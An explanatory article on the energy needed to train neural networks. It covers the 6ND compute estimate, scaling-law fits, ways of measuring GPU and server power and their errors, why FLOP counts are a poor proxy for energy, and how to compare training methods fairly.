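# Energy-efficient neural network training: what fewer epochs and smaller models can and cannot deliver

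## What determines the energy needed to train a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose outputs depend on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A small image classifier may have under a million parameters, while a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions. Training is the search for good parameter values. A computer runs the network on some examples, calculates how to change each parameter to improve the outputs slightly, makes the changes, and repeats the process with more examples thousands or millions of times. The chips that do these calculations use electricity. Energy-efficient training means producing an equally good network with less electricity. Two common ways to attempt this are to train for less time and to train a network with fewer parameters.

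Public concern about the energy used to train neural networks goes back to 2019. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) ran popular language-processing networks for up to a day each, sampled the chips' power draw, and scaled the result up to the training times reported by the networks' developers. They estimated 201 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for a translation network with 213 million parameters and 656,347 kWh for an automated search for a better version of it. The search estimate was far too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at Google, where the search had been run, cut the estimate of its emissions by a factor of 88 in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*.

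A month after Strubell's paper, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues asked researchers in *Green AI* (2019) to report efficiency alongside accuracy. In their sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, between 75% and 90% aimed at accuracy, depending on the conference. They also estimated the computation behind a result by multiplying the computation needed to process one example by the size of the training set and the number of experiments. As they acknowledged, this formula leaves out repeated passes through the data. It also leaves out electricity use. Both are easy to add once the steps of a training run are clear.

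### Inside a training run

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often parts of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts each token from the ones before it. By convention, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training.

In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, which outputs a probability for each possible next token at every position. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong these outputs are, and training tries to lower it. For language models, it is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so a loss of 2.17 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change with each parameter. The optimiser is the rule that uses the gradient to update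 the parameters. AdamW is the usual optimiser, so it is also the usual baseline, the standard method against which researchers compare new ones. One update is a step, and one complete pass through the training data is an epoch.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained by default for 250,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. They therefore processed about 131 billion tokens from a training set of roughly 22 billion, which is nearly six epochs. Developers of larger models usually have enough text to go through most of it about once. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They went through their Wikipedia text 3.4 times but used only about a fifth of their news articles. For a model like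 Chinchilla, training for fewer epochs means training on fewer tokens.

The learning-rate schedule sets how large the updates are at each point in the run. Kaplan's team raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps and then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. The schedule has to fit the length of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues saw clearly worse results when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run, so stopping a long run early generally gives a worse network than planning a short one from the start.

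A network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones. Researchers therefore hold some data out of training and measure loss or accuracy on it. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, held out 660 million tokens as a test set. Running the trained network to get outputs, called inference, needs only the forward pass and uses energy beyond that spent on training.

### Energy as a product of factors

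Power is the rate of energy use. One watt is one joule per second, and energy is power multiplied by time, so a 700-watt chip running for an hour uses 0.7 kWh, or about 2.5 million joules. Halving a chip's power draw saves no energy if training then takes twice as long.

For a single training run:

**energy = examples processed × FLOPs per example × joules per FLOP actually achieved, plus idle and cooling overhead**

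A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second, and a training run's compute is its total number of FLOPs. Training for fewer epochs reduces the number of examples processed, and using a smaller model reduces the FLOPs per example. Better hardware and shorter number formats reduce the joules per FLOP. For example, NVIDIA lists twice as many operations per second for its H100 chip with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, under the same 700-watt power limit.

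Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a run achieves on the model's own arithmetic, and it is usually well under half in large runs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38% to 43% for a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,000 H100s. *MLSYSIM* (2026) lists several causes of lost utilisation: slow chips that hold up the others, uneven loads, pauses to save progress, and throttling when chips get hot. Runs may also recompute intermediate values to save memory, which is partly why one run on 6,144 Google TPU chips used 57.8% of peak FLOP/s in total but only 46.2% on the model's own operations.

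Utilisation is a poor way to compare the energy efficiency of different chips, which depends on watts divided by achieved FLOP/s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% utilisation in steady running on NVIDIA's newer B300, or 18% when slow restarts are included. But 21% of the B300's peak is about 470 trillion FLOP/s, more than Meta got from each H100 at 43%.

Besides the training chips, energy goes to the servers' ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, and to cooling the building. Operators measure the building's overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. Strubell's team used the 2018 world average of 1.58, while the Google site in Patterson's study had a PUE of 1.11. PUE does not count the other parts of the server as overhead, yet GPUs, the graphics processors that do most training, account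 for only about 40% of power use in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. GPUs also use energy while they wait for work. In one stage of a recent project, GPUs that were idle about three quarters of the time still averaged 130 to 220 watts.

These factors affect one another, so cutting the operations by a third does not always cut the energy by a third. Patterson and colleagues compared two translation networks trained to roughly the same accuracy on the same eight GPUs, one with 210 million parameters and one with 130 million and a better design. The smaller network needed 36% fewer operations, but the GPUs ran at 4.7 trillion FLOP/s instead of 6.7 trillion, and energy fell by only 16%, from 221 to 185 kWh. Training the larger network on Google's TPU v2 chips took the same number of operations but used only 40 kWh. A smaller model also generally has to process more examples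 to reach the same loss.

### Where 6ND comes from

For language models there is a handy shortcut for the first two factors together:

**compute ≈ 6ND**

In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so N parameters require 2N operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, or 4N, because at each layer it computes how the loss depends on the layer's parameters and, separately, on its inputs. The input gradients are then used to compute the gradients for the layer before. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

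The shortcut leaves out the arithmetic a language model uses to compare tokens with one another (attention). This arithmetic involves no parameters and grows with the length of the text in view. Kaplan and colleagues omitted it because it was small for their models. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the shortcut with a full count that included attention and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10 for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. An error of at most 10% is small compared with the uncertainty about utilisation.

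The 6ND formula assumes a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters at a time, and for those N has to be the number of active parameters, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The formula also doesn't work for most image classifiers. Their convolutional layers apply the same few parameters at many positions in an image, so the operations per image can far exceed six times the parameter count, and one has to add them up layer by layer.

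### A 7-billion-parameter example

Training a dense model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens requires 6 × 7 billion × 140 billion, or about 5.9×10²¹, FLOPs.

NVIDIA's datasheet gives the H100 a peak rate of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, but that figure applies only when half the values are zero in a special pattern. The peak for ordinary arithmetic is 989 trillion. At 40% utilisation, in line with Meta's experience, the chip runs at about 396 trillion FLOP/s and the job takes about 4,100 chip-hours. That could be one chip for nearly six months or 64 chips for under three days, and the energy is the same if utilisation doesn't drop. At 700 watts per chip, the job uses 2.9 megawatt-hours (MWh), about as much as a 3-kilowatt heater running continuously for forty days. Each operation uses roughly 1.8 trillionths of a joule.

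This estimate covers the energy of the chips alone, before accounting for server overhead and PUE. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) notes that developers seldom publish measured consumption, so outsiders generally have to estimate it.

An exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the open Olmo models. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the power draw of each GPU several times a second while the institute built Olmo 3. They multiplied the result by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. The main training run of the 7-billion-parameter model, on 6 trillion tokens, used 234,475 H100-hours and about 304 MWh. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, trained on a single GPU drawing around 350 watts.

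| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Chip-hours | Energy, chips only | Energy with overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L20-Edu-135M* | 135 million | 10 billion | 72 | 25 kWh | not given |
| Worked example | 7 billion | 140 billion | 4,100 | 2.9 MWh | 6.0 MWh |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 234,475 | 146 MWh | 304 MWh |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1,050,287 | 681 MWh | 1,423 MWh |

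The chips-only figures for Olmo come from dividing out the two multipliers, and the last column of the worked example uses the same multipliers. The identity matches the measurements fairly well. Scaled up to 6 trillion tokens, the example predicts about 259 MWh with overhead, compared with the 304 MWh recorded. Most of the gap comes from the example's assumption of 40% utilisation, which is slightly too high, since utilisation works out at about 30% for Olmo 3 7B. The GPUs also drew about 620 watts rather than their rated 700, which narrowed the gap.

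The larger Olmo model has 4.6 times the parameters of the smaller one and took 4.7 times the energy to train. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the larger model's training schedule ended early, at 5.5 trillion tokens, which makes the two ratios slightly closer than they would otherwise have been. The small single-GPU run used a less powerful chip than the H100 runs and several times as much energy per operation.

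Each of the four rows covers a single run, but the number of experiments in Schwartz's rule still matters. Morrison and colleagues found that trial runs, failed runs and other development took 82% of the GPU-hours used to create the Olmo 3 models.

### What the energy buys

Cutting N or D always lowers the energy of a run, and usually leaves a worse network. A fairer quantity is therefore energy to target, the energy used until a run reaches a stated loss or accuracy. To connect that with N and D one needs to know how the loss depends on them, and Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a formula, fitted to more than 400 language models:

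**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, because even an ideal predictor would often be wrong about the next token. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain however long training lasted. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens, which limits both the data and the number of steps. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

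The constants in the 2022 paper were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and could not reproduce the original fit. The fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed, and rounding in the printed values made matters worse. The refit gives:

**L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658**

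For 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the terms are 1.82, 0.18 and 0.17, for a loss of 2.17. Doubling N cuts the second term by about a fifth, and doubling D cuts the third by about a fifth. Either change doubles the compute. The second and third terms are nearly equal because the example has 20 tokens per parameter, close to what the refit implies is compute-optimal, meaning the split between parameters and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

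The constants are fairly safe to use for the 7-billion-parameter example, since the original runs went up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, but not for forecasting a model that takes hundreds of times more compute. Individually they are loose (the standard error on B is 1,293), though errors in one tend to offset errors in another. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts behind the fit were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the choice made no meaningful difference to the constants or to the ratio of 20. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of training runs, looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as the standard fit, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest run's compute. The resulting estimates of the compute needed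 to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The form of the equation may not be the best available either. In *Skaling* (2026), a version in which the N and D terms interact predicted unseen runs more accurately in most cases.

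## How is training energy measured, and can operation counts replace measurement?

Researchers can measure a training run's electricity use at the wall socket, inside the server, or on the training chip. Readings taken closer to the chip cover less of the equipment but make it easier to separate training from the machine's other work. Many published figures are instead estimates made by multiplying a chip's rated power by the running time, or operation counts with no energy figure.

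### From the wall socket to the chip

A wall meter sits between the socket and the computer's plug and records all the electricity the computer draws, including the losses in its power supply. The simplest cost less than €10. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, pointed a camera at one and had a program read the digits. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated laboratory meter to the four power supplies of a server with four H100s. A wall meter leaves out the building's cooling, and it cannot separate the training program's energy use from that of other programs on the same machine. Plug-in meters don't suit data centres, where Fischer suggests power strips that meter each outlet.

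Researchers can measure a single graphics card by putting a meter into its power cables. A card can draw up to 75 watts through its slot on the motherboard and the rest through separate cables, so this takes several sensors at once. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) presents the design of a meter that costs under €100 in parts and takes 20,000 readings a second, compared with 1 to 10 a second for typical whole-computer meters. An in-line meter doesn't measure the computer's processor, memory, fans or anything else outside the card. Somebody also has to open the machine to fit it, which rules it out for rented computers.

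Most modern servers have a baseboard management controller, a chip that can record the whole machine's power without extra equipment. Kocher and colleagues note that these systems usually store only one reading every five minutes, which is enough to measure a steady load lasting days but not a ten-minute run.

Training-energy figures most often come from the sensor on the GPU. NVIDIA's cards have a small resistor in the power path, and the voltage across it shows how much current is flowing. Programs read the result through NVML, NVIDIA's management library, or through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that calls NVML. Both come with the driver and need no special permission, but they cover only the graphics card.

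Intel CPUs have energy counters called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), which cover the processor and, on many servers, the memory. AMD CPUs have similar counters. Linux has restricted access to these counters since 2020 because of a security flaw, so reading them typically requires administrator rights (Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence, 2026, *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*). Ordinary users of a shared cluster often don't have those rights.

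Even added together, the GPU and processor readings fall well short of the server's total power draw. On Kocher's server, the laboratory meter showed 783 watts more than the chip sensors and counters combined when the machine was idle. The difference was 811 watts while the processors calculated prime numbers and 941 watts in a stress test. Each difference exceeds the 700-watt limit of an H100. Fans and power-supply losses presumably account for much of the gap.

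### How accurate the chip's own sensor is

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and checked the power readings of those in their own laboratory against an in-line meter. NVIDIA's documentation listed the readings as accurate to within 5 watts. They found that the error instead grew with the power and was mostly within ±5%, which is 35 watts on a 700-watt chip. They attributed the error to small manufacturing differences between the cards' resistors. Two cards of the same model could be off by different amounts and in different directions. On any one card, however, the reading increased almost perfectly linearly with the true power.

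Timing caused larger errors. The sensors on the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, update every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averages power over only 25 of those milliseconds and misses whatever the chip draws during the other 75. On an A100, a program lasting about a third of a second produced readings from 80 to 200 watts. Newer H100 drivers report a one-second average by default and offer the 25-millisecond average as a separate "instant" option. On NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU, the averaging window is only 20 milliseconds, and the "instant" GPU reading also included the CPU's power.

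Yang and colleagues then measured nine real programs by running each once and adding up the energy from nvidia-smi's power readings. The results were off by 39% on average and by up to 70%. They reduced the error to about 5% by repeating each program for at least 32 rounds or 5 seconds, discarding the start-up period, and running four trials with random pauses between them. On the A100, they also inserted short delays so that the 25-millisecond window fell on different parts of the work. The remaining error was the card's own bias, which they could nearly remove by calibrating the card against the meter.

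A training run lasts far longer than 5 seconds, so most of the timing error should average out. An exception is when each step takes almost exactly a multiple of 100 milliseconds, because the sensor may then measure the same quarter of the step each time. In tests on the A100 with a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the energy readings had a standard deviation of up to 30%.

Kocher and colleagues tested longer jobs while studying a benchmark that supplies energy figures for architecture search, the automated search for good network designs. They trained 500 small image classifiers on an H100 and measured the energy with both nvidia-smi and the laboratory meter. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.99 over complete training runs, but only 0.64 over single epochs, which lasted about 12 seconds each. In 39% of the epochs, the benchmark's program had collected ten or fewer nvidia-smi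 readings when it should have collected more than a hundred. Excluding those epochs raised the single-epoch correlation to 0.95. In a smaller follow-up with 20 networks, reading the sensor directly through NVML gave a correlation of 0.99 even for single epochs. The fault therefore lay in how the program called nvidia-smi, though Kocher's team did not find out why it happened.

Despite a correlation of 0.99 with the meter, nvidia-smi gave consistently lower energy readings over complete runs on one GPU. The median error was 8.3 watt-hours, about 12% of the median training energy of 67 watt-hours. Some of this error may come from how Kocher and colleagues calculated the GPU's share of the meter reading. They subtracted the power used by the processor and memory, plus an estimated 811 watts for the rest of the server. The GPU drew only 146 to 305 watts, so a 25-watt mistake in the subtraction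 would explain an error of this size.

### Estimates made by software

CodeCarbon is a free Python library that adds up the energy the GPU, processor and memory use while a program runs. According to CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, the GPU figure comes from NVML, or from AMD's equivalent, and the processor figure from RAPL if the program has access to it. Without RAPL, the library usually takes the processor's rated power and scales it by how busy the processor is. The memory figure is almost always an estimate based on how much memory the machine has. The library leaves out disks, network equipment and cooling, and uses a PUE of 1.0 unless the user enters another value. If several people share a GPU, it counts the whole card's energy for each run.

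Measurement settings can affect the reported energy as much as the hardware does. When CodeCarbon has to estimate the processor's power, it uses one formula for the whole machine and another for a single program. When the processor is half busy, the first gives 21% of rated power and the second gives 50%. Runs measured under different settings are therefore not comparable, even on the same computer.

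Fischer compared CodeCarbon with the wall meter for inference on 50 trained networks, using a workstation with an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. CodeCarbon's figures tracked the true consumption but were consistently 20–30% too low. Fischer also estimated energy by multiplying rated power by running time, which gave results from 40% too low to 40% too high. This method overstated the energy of small networks, which don't keep the chip busy, and understated that of large ones. The error of up to 40% given in the paper's summary covers both methods. CodeCarbon should also read low for training, because it leaves out the same parts of the machine, but the percentage may well differ.

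On Kocher's server, CodeCarbon's estimate for training was only about 10% too low, partly because two errors happened to offset each other. The version used there assumed 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes of memory, or 750 watts in total, but the memory actually drew 12 watts. The excess made up for most of the roughly 800 watts that the chip sensors and counters missed. CodeCarbon's developers have since adopted a more realistic memory formula, which gives at most about 126 watts for any machine. With that formula, the estimate for the same server would be more than 600 watts lower and much less accurate.

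Estimating energy after the fact is even less reliable. The popular online calculator ML CO2 Impact multiplies the GPU's rated power by the hours the user enters. Green Algorithms also adjusts for GPU usage and accounts for memory and PUE. In *How to use model architecture and training environment to estimate the energy*, del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers in three computing environments and found that power did not always rise in proportion to GPU usage, which undermines Green Algorithms' usage adjustment. Their own estimation methods were at least twice as precise.

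### Which errors cancel

Someone comparing two training methods mostly wants to know the ratio of their energies, and some measurement errors cancel in a ratio. If a card's sensor reads 4% low for both methods, the percentage saving is unaffected. This works only if both runs use the same physical card, because another card of the same model has its own error. Errors in the assumed PUE also cancel if both runs are in the same building and the researcher uses the same value for both.

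Leaving the rest of the server out of the measurement has a different effect, because it draws roughly constant power throughout the run. Its energy therefore depends on the run's length and hardly at all on how hard the GPU works. Suppose a baseline run keeps one H100 at 600 watts for 10 hours, and three other methods each cut the GPU's energy by 20%. The table adds 800 watts for the rest of the server, close to what Kocher and colleagues measured. In the last column, four GPUs run similar jobs and share the 800 watts equally.

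| Method | GPU only | With server, one GPU in use | With server, four GPUs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 600 W for 10 hours | 6.0 kWh | 14.0 kWh | 8.0 kWh |
| Shorter run: 600 W for 8 hours | 4.8 kWh (−20%) | 11.2 kWh (−20%) | 6.4 kWh (−20%) |
| Lower power: 480 W for 10 hours | 4.8 kWh (−20%) | 12.8 kWh (−9%) | 6.8 kWh (−15%) |
| Lower power, slower: 436 W for 11 hours | 4.8 kWh (−20%) | 13.6 kWh (−3%) | 7.0 kWh (−13%) |

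Shorter training saves energy across the whole server, whereas a saving from lower GPU power is proportionally smaller for the whole server and can mostly disappear if the run also takes longer. This matters for small models, which often leave a large GPU partly idle and so reduce its power more than its running time.

### Could a 20% saving be a measurement error?

If a paper claims that a new method saves 20%, whether the instruments can support the claim depends on how its authors used them.

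Energy comparisons between two methods are most reliable when both run for hours on the same GPU, with NVML readings throughout. The GPU's measurement bias then largely cancels, leaving the variation between repeats of the same job. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues found a standard deviation of no more than 1.5% in their energy measurements. A 20% difference is far outside that range, but it still applies only to the GPU.

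If the runs used two different cards, each sensor could be off by 5% in either direction. A measured saving of 20% could then mean a true saving of anywhere from about 12% to 28%. The new method would still use less energy, but a measured saving of 8% might be no saving. Running the methods on several cards, or swapping the cards and repeating the test, would narrow the range.

Mixing instruments is worse, because the change of tool could account for the whole claimed saving. If the baseline's energy came from a wall meter and the new method's from CodeCarbon, an error like the one Fischer found would make two identical runs appear to differ by 20–30%. Comparing a new measurement with a figure from someone else's paper creates a similar problem, since that figure may or may not include the processor, the memory and the cooling.

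A single measurement of a very short run cannot support a claimed 20% energy saving, because the average error in Yang's tests was 39%. If energy is calculated as rated power multiplied by time, the claimed saving reflects only a shorter run. This calculation leaves out any saving from lower power and overstates the saving when a method finishes sooner by working the chip harder.

### Why equal operation counts can take unequal energy

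Counting operations requires none of these instruments. A researcher can calculate the FLOPs from a network's design before running it, and the count is the same on every computer. But the count can stand in for energy only if each operation uses about the same amount of energy, and often that isn't true.

One reason is that a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. When it is low, the arithmetic units are idle much of the time, but the chip still uses power.

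NVIDIA's P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016, can move 732 billion bytes a second and perform at most about 10.6 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, which take up 4 bytes each. It therefore needs at least 14 or 15 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Multiplying two 768-by-768 matrices takes about 906 million operations and at least 7.1 million bytes of memory traffic, which gives at most 128 operations per byte, well above that threshold. A 7×7 depthwise convolution, which slides a separate small filter over each channel of an image, performs 98 operations for each number it outputs. Even if the chip reads every input only once, it moves 8 bytes per output, which gives about 12 operations per byte, so the arithmetic units have to wait for data however well the code is written.

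In *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026) trained seven image classifiers that differ in this respect. They trained each for 40 epochs on the same 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, using two P100s, and measured energy with NVML. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches (32 or 16 pixels wide) and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Most of their computation is large matrix multiplication. ConvNeXt-Tiny is a convolutional network that uses 7×7 depthwise convolutions. One GFLOP is a billion FLOPs, and the counts are for one forward pass.

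| Network | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs per image | Hours | kWh | Average watts, both GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2.5 | 0.113 | 1.1 | 0.137 | 128 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.5 | 0.433 | 1.6 | 0.287 | 185 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 0.772 | 2.2 | 0.457 | 209 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 7.8 | 1.139 | 3.0 | 0.611 | 207 |
| ViT-B/32 | 88.2 | 8.727 | 2.8 | 0.833 | 302 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 28.6 | 8.911 | 10.6 | 2.579 | 242 |
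| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 33.701 | 9.1 | 3.026 | 333 |

ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/32 both need about 8.8 GFLOPs per image, but ConvNeXt-Tiny used 3.1 times as much energy. It ran 3.9 times as long at about 0.8 times the power, which is consistent with the chip being idle much of the time. ConvNeXt-Tiny used nearly as much energy as ViT-B/16, which performs almost four times as many operations.

Across all seven networks, the correlation between GFLOPs and energy was 0.85, but with so few points the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.98. Energy also did not rise in proportion to operations. ViT-B/16 performs about 300 times as many operations as MobileNetV3-Small but used only 22 times the energy.

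Running time correlated better with energy than operation counts did, at 0.97 on the same figures, because it includes time the hardware spends waiting. But it doesn't account for differences in power. For example, ConvNeXt-Tiny ran 17% longer than ViT-B/16 but used 15% less energy.

Cortes and colleagues ran each network only once. They used old chips with much less memory bandwidth than current ones, so the penalty for depthwise convolutions is probably smaller today. They also did not profile the runs to see where the time went. If the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, the two chips reached only about 5% of their peak speed for ViT-B/32, 1.3% for ConvNeXt-Tiny and less than 0.2% for MobileNetV3-Small. At such low rates, something besides memory, such as loading the images, may well have slowed the training.

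The reported accuracies are harder to explain. The correct label was among EfficientNet-B0's top five predictions for 97.15% of the validation images, supposedly after training on only ten photographs per class. When the network was introduced, it reached about 93% after training on the full set of 1.28 million. Either the convolutional networks started from parameters already trained on ImageNet, or there was a mistake in the testing. The energy comparison can still be valid, since every network processed the same images the same number of times. But the figures shouldn't be used to judge how much energy each design needs to reach a given accuracy.

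### Small design changes and parameter counts

Even layers of the same type can take different amounts of time to perform the same number of FLOPs. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated an earlier study of convolutional layers on an RTX 4090, timing 2,000 forward passes for each layer. They didn't measure energy, but the chip draws power throughout a forward pass. When they enlarged the filters and shrank the image to keep the FLOPs constant, the time generally rose, but in one series it suddenly fell by about 47% at a certain filter size. Beyond that size, a layer with 150 input and 150 output channels was faster than one with 100 of each, although it needed 2.25 times as many operations.

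Tiny changes in a layer's size also affected its speed. In one test, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of 4 ran 17–20% faster than layers with slightly more or fewer channels. Trimming a layer from 256 channels to 255 would therefore lower the FLOPs but probably make it slower. Barba Roque and Cruz suspect that these differences come from the chip's cache sizes and NVIDIA's software, which chooses between several ways of computing a convolution. The earlier study had proposed a formula to correct FLOPs for such effects. On the newer card, the formula worked in a couple of the tests but gave times that were far too short in most of the others. Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess some details of the original method, so the errors may come partly from the formula and partly from the replication.

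Parameter count is a weaker guide than FLOPs because it doesn't reflect how often the network uses each parameter. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues showed this with a ten-layer convolutional network. When they increased the stride, the distance the filters move at each step, from two to seven pixels, the number of parameters stayed the same while the FLOPs, running time and energy all fell. In a plain fully connected network, which uses each parameter once per example, all four quantities rose together as they added layers. They tested only inference and took their energy figures from CodeCarbon, whose constant bias would not hide this pattern. The Cortes table shows the same problem for training. ViT-B/16 has slightly fewer parameters than ViT-B/32 but used 3.6 times the energy, because its patches are smaller and it has to process more of them. Parameters and FLOPs were also unreliable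 predictors in BUTTER-E, a large-scale set of measurements of small networks.

### Adding utilisation, and when FLOPs are enough

FLOPs are more useful when combined with the utilisation that a run achieves. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, tested how well utilisation predicts power in almost 3,000 short training runs of language models, using six types of GPU, three number formats and batches of 1 to 128 sequences. For each GPU, they fitted a straight line in which power rises with utilisation. The predictions were off by 3.5% to 13.7% on average, depending on the GPU. Fitting a separate line for each combination of GPU, number format and batch size cut the error to about 1%, not far above the variation between repeated runs. These errors are for the runs used to fit the lines, so predictions for new runs could be somewhat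 worse.

The "GPU utilisation" percentage that nvidia-smi displays differs from this utilisation. It is the share of time in which the chip was running anything at all. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, it was 40–55% on the NVIDIA cards with one sequence per batch, when the chips were achieving less than 1% of their peak speed. On AMD's MI210 it was 100% in every run, but a chip can show 100% while spending most of its time waiting for memory.

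The results also show why energy per operation varies so much. With 128 sequences per batch, the A100 averaged 28.1% utilisation and drew 307 watts. With a single sequence, it averaged 0.4% and still drew 189 watts, so each operation used roughly forty times as much energy. A straight line through these two points gives

**power ≈ 187 + 4.3 × U watts**

where U is utilisation in percent. The time for a fixed number of operations is proportional to 1/U, so the energy is proportional to 187/U + 4.3. Doubling utilisation from 14% to 28% raises the power by about a quarter and halves the time, which cuts the energy by 38% without removing a single operation. The same effect works against anyone who shrinks a model. If a smaller network uses the chip less well, part of the expected saving disappears, as happened with the two translation networks in Patterson's study.

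The line is only a rough guide at low utilisation. Enskat and Wiesner found that one line per GPU fitted the single-sequence runs badly, because the speed of those runs depended on memory rather than arithmetic. They used only one GPU at a time, so their results don't cover the power that chips use while exchanging data in a large cluster. They also turned off some common software optimisations.

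FLOPs are a good enough guide to energy use when the energy per operation stays about the same between runs. This is a reasonable assumption for large dense language models of similar design, trained on the same type of chip with the same software, number format and similar batch sizes. Most of their computation is large matrix multiplication, and their developers have a strong financial reason to keep the chips busy. The two Olmo 3 models fit this description, and their energy use rose almost exactly in proportion to their parameter counts. Even the two vision transformers on the old P100s came fairly close, with one using 3.9 times the operations and 3.6 times the energy of the other.

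FLOPs are a poor guide to energy use when comparing different network designs, chips or number formats, or when small networks leave a large GPU mostly idle. Converting them to kilowatt-hours also requires the energy per operation. The easiest way to get this figure is to run a few hundred steps of the actual job, read the power through NVML, and scale up. Guessing the utilisation instead is less accurate, and left the estimate scaled up from the 7-billion-parameter example about 15% below the energy recorded for Olmo 3 7B. An error of that size matters little when one run needs twice the operations of another, but it is too large for checking a claimed saving of 10% or 20%.

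## What makes a comparison of two training methods fair?

A comparison of two training methods can mislead even when both energy readings are accurate. Suppose a researcher trains one network with AdamW and another with a new method, and the second run uses 30% less energy. The new method may be more efficient, but the second network may also perform worse, the AdamW run may have had poor settings, or the difference may be due to chance.

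### What has to be equal

Both methods have to reach the same accuracy or loss. Otherwise a method can save energy by producing a worse network. *Beyond Backpropagation* (Spyra, 2025) compared several training algorithms on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. A version of the Cascaded-Forward algorithm used 19% less energy than standard training but classified only 66% of the test images correctly, compared with 79% for standard training. Much smaller gaps in accuracy or loss also matter. By the formula refitted to Hoffmann's data, training the 7-billion-parameter example on 280 billion tokens instead of 140 billion doubles the energy but lowers the loss only from 2.17 to 2.13. A method that nearly matches the baseline's loss at half the energy may therefore save no energy compared with training the baseline on fewer tokens.

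Both methods also need equally careful tuning of their hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the peak learning rate. If the new method's settings come from a long search and the baseline's from an old paper, the search may explain any difference in their results. The best settings differ between methods, so giving both the same ones doesn't solve this. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) quotes advice from the developers of Lion, a newer optimiser, to use a learning rate 3 to 10 times lower than AdamW's.

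Tuning itself uses energy, and a comparison that leaves it out favours methods that need a lot of tuning. Spyra tried 30 to 50 settings for each method, generally without recording the energy used. On CIFAR-10, the most successful new method, Mono-Forward, saved 2.2 watt-hours per run. If each trial used as much energy as a final Mono-Forward run, the tuning took 95 to 159 watt-hours. Someone who already had a well-tuned standard method would have to train the network with Mono-Forward 44 to 73 times after tuning to save that much energy.

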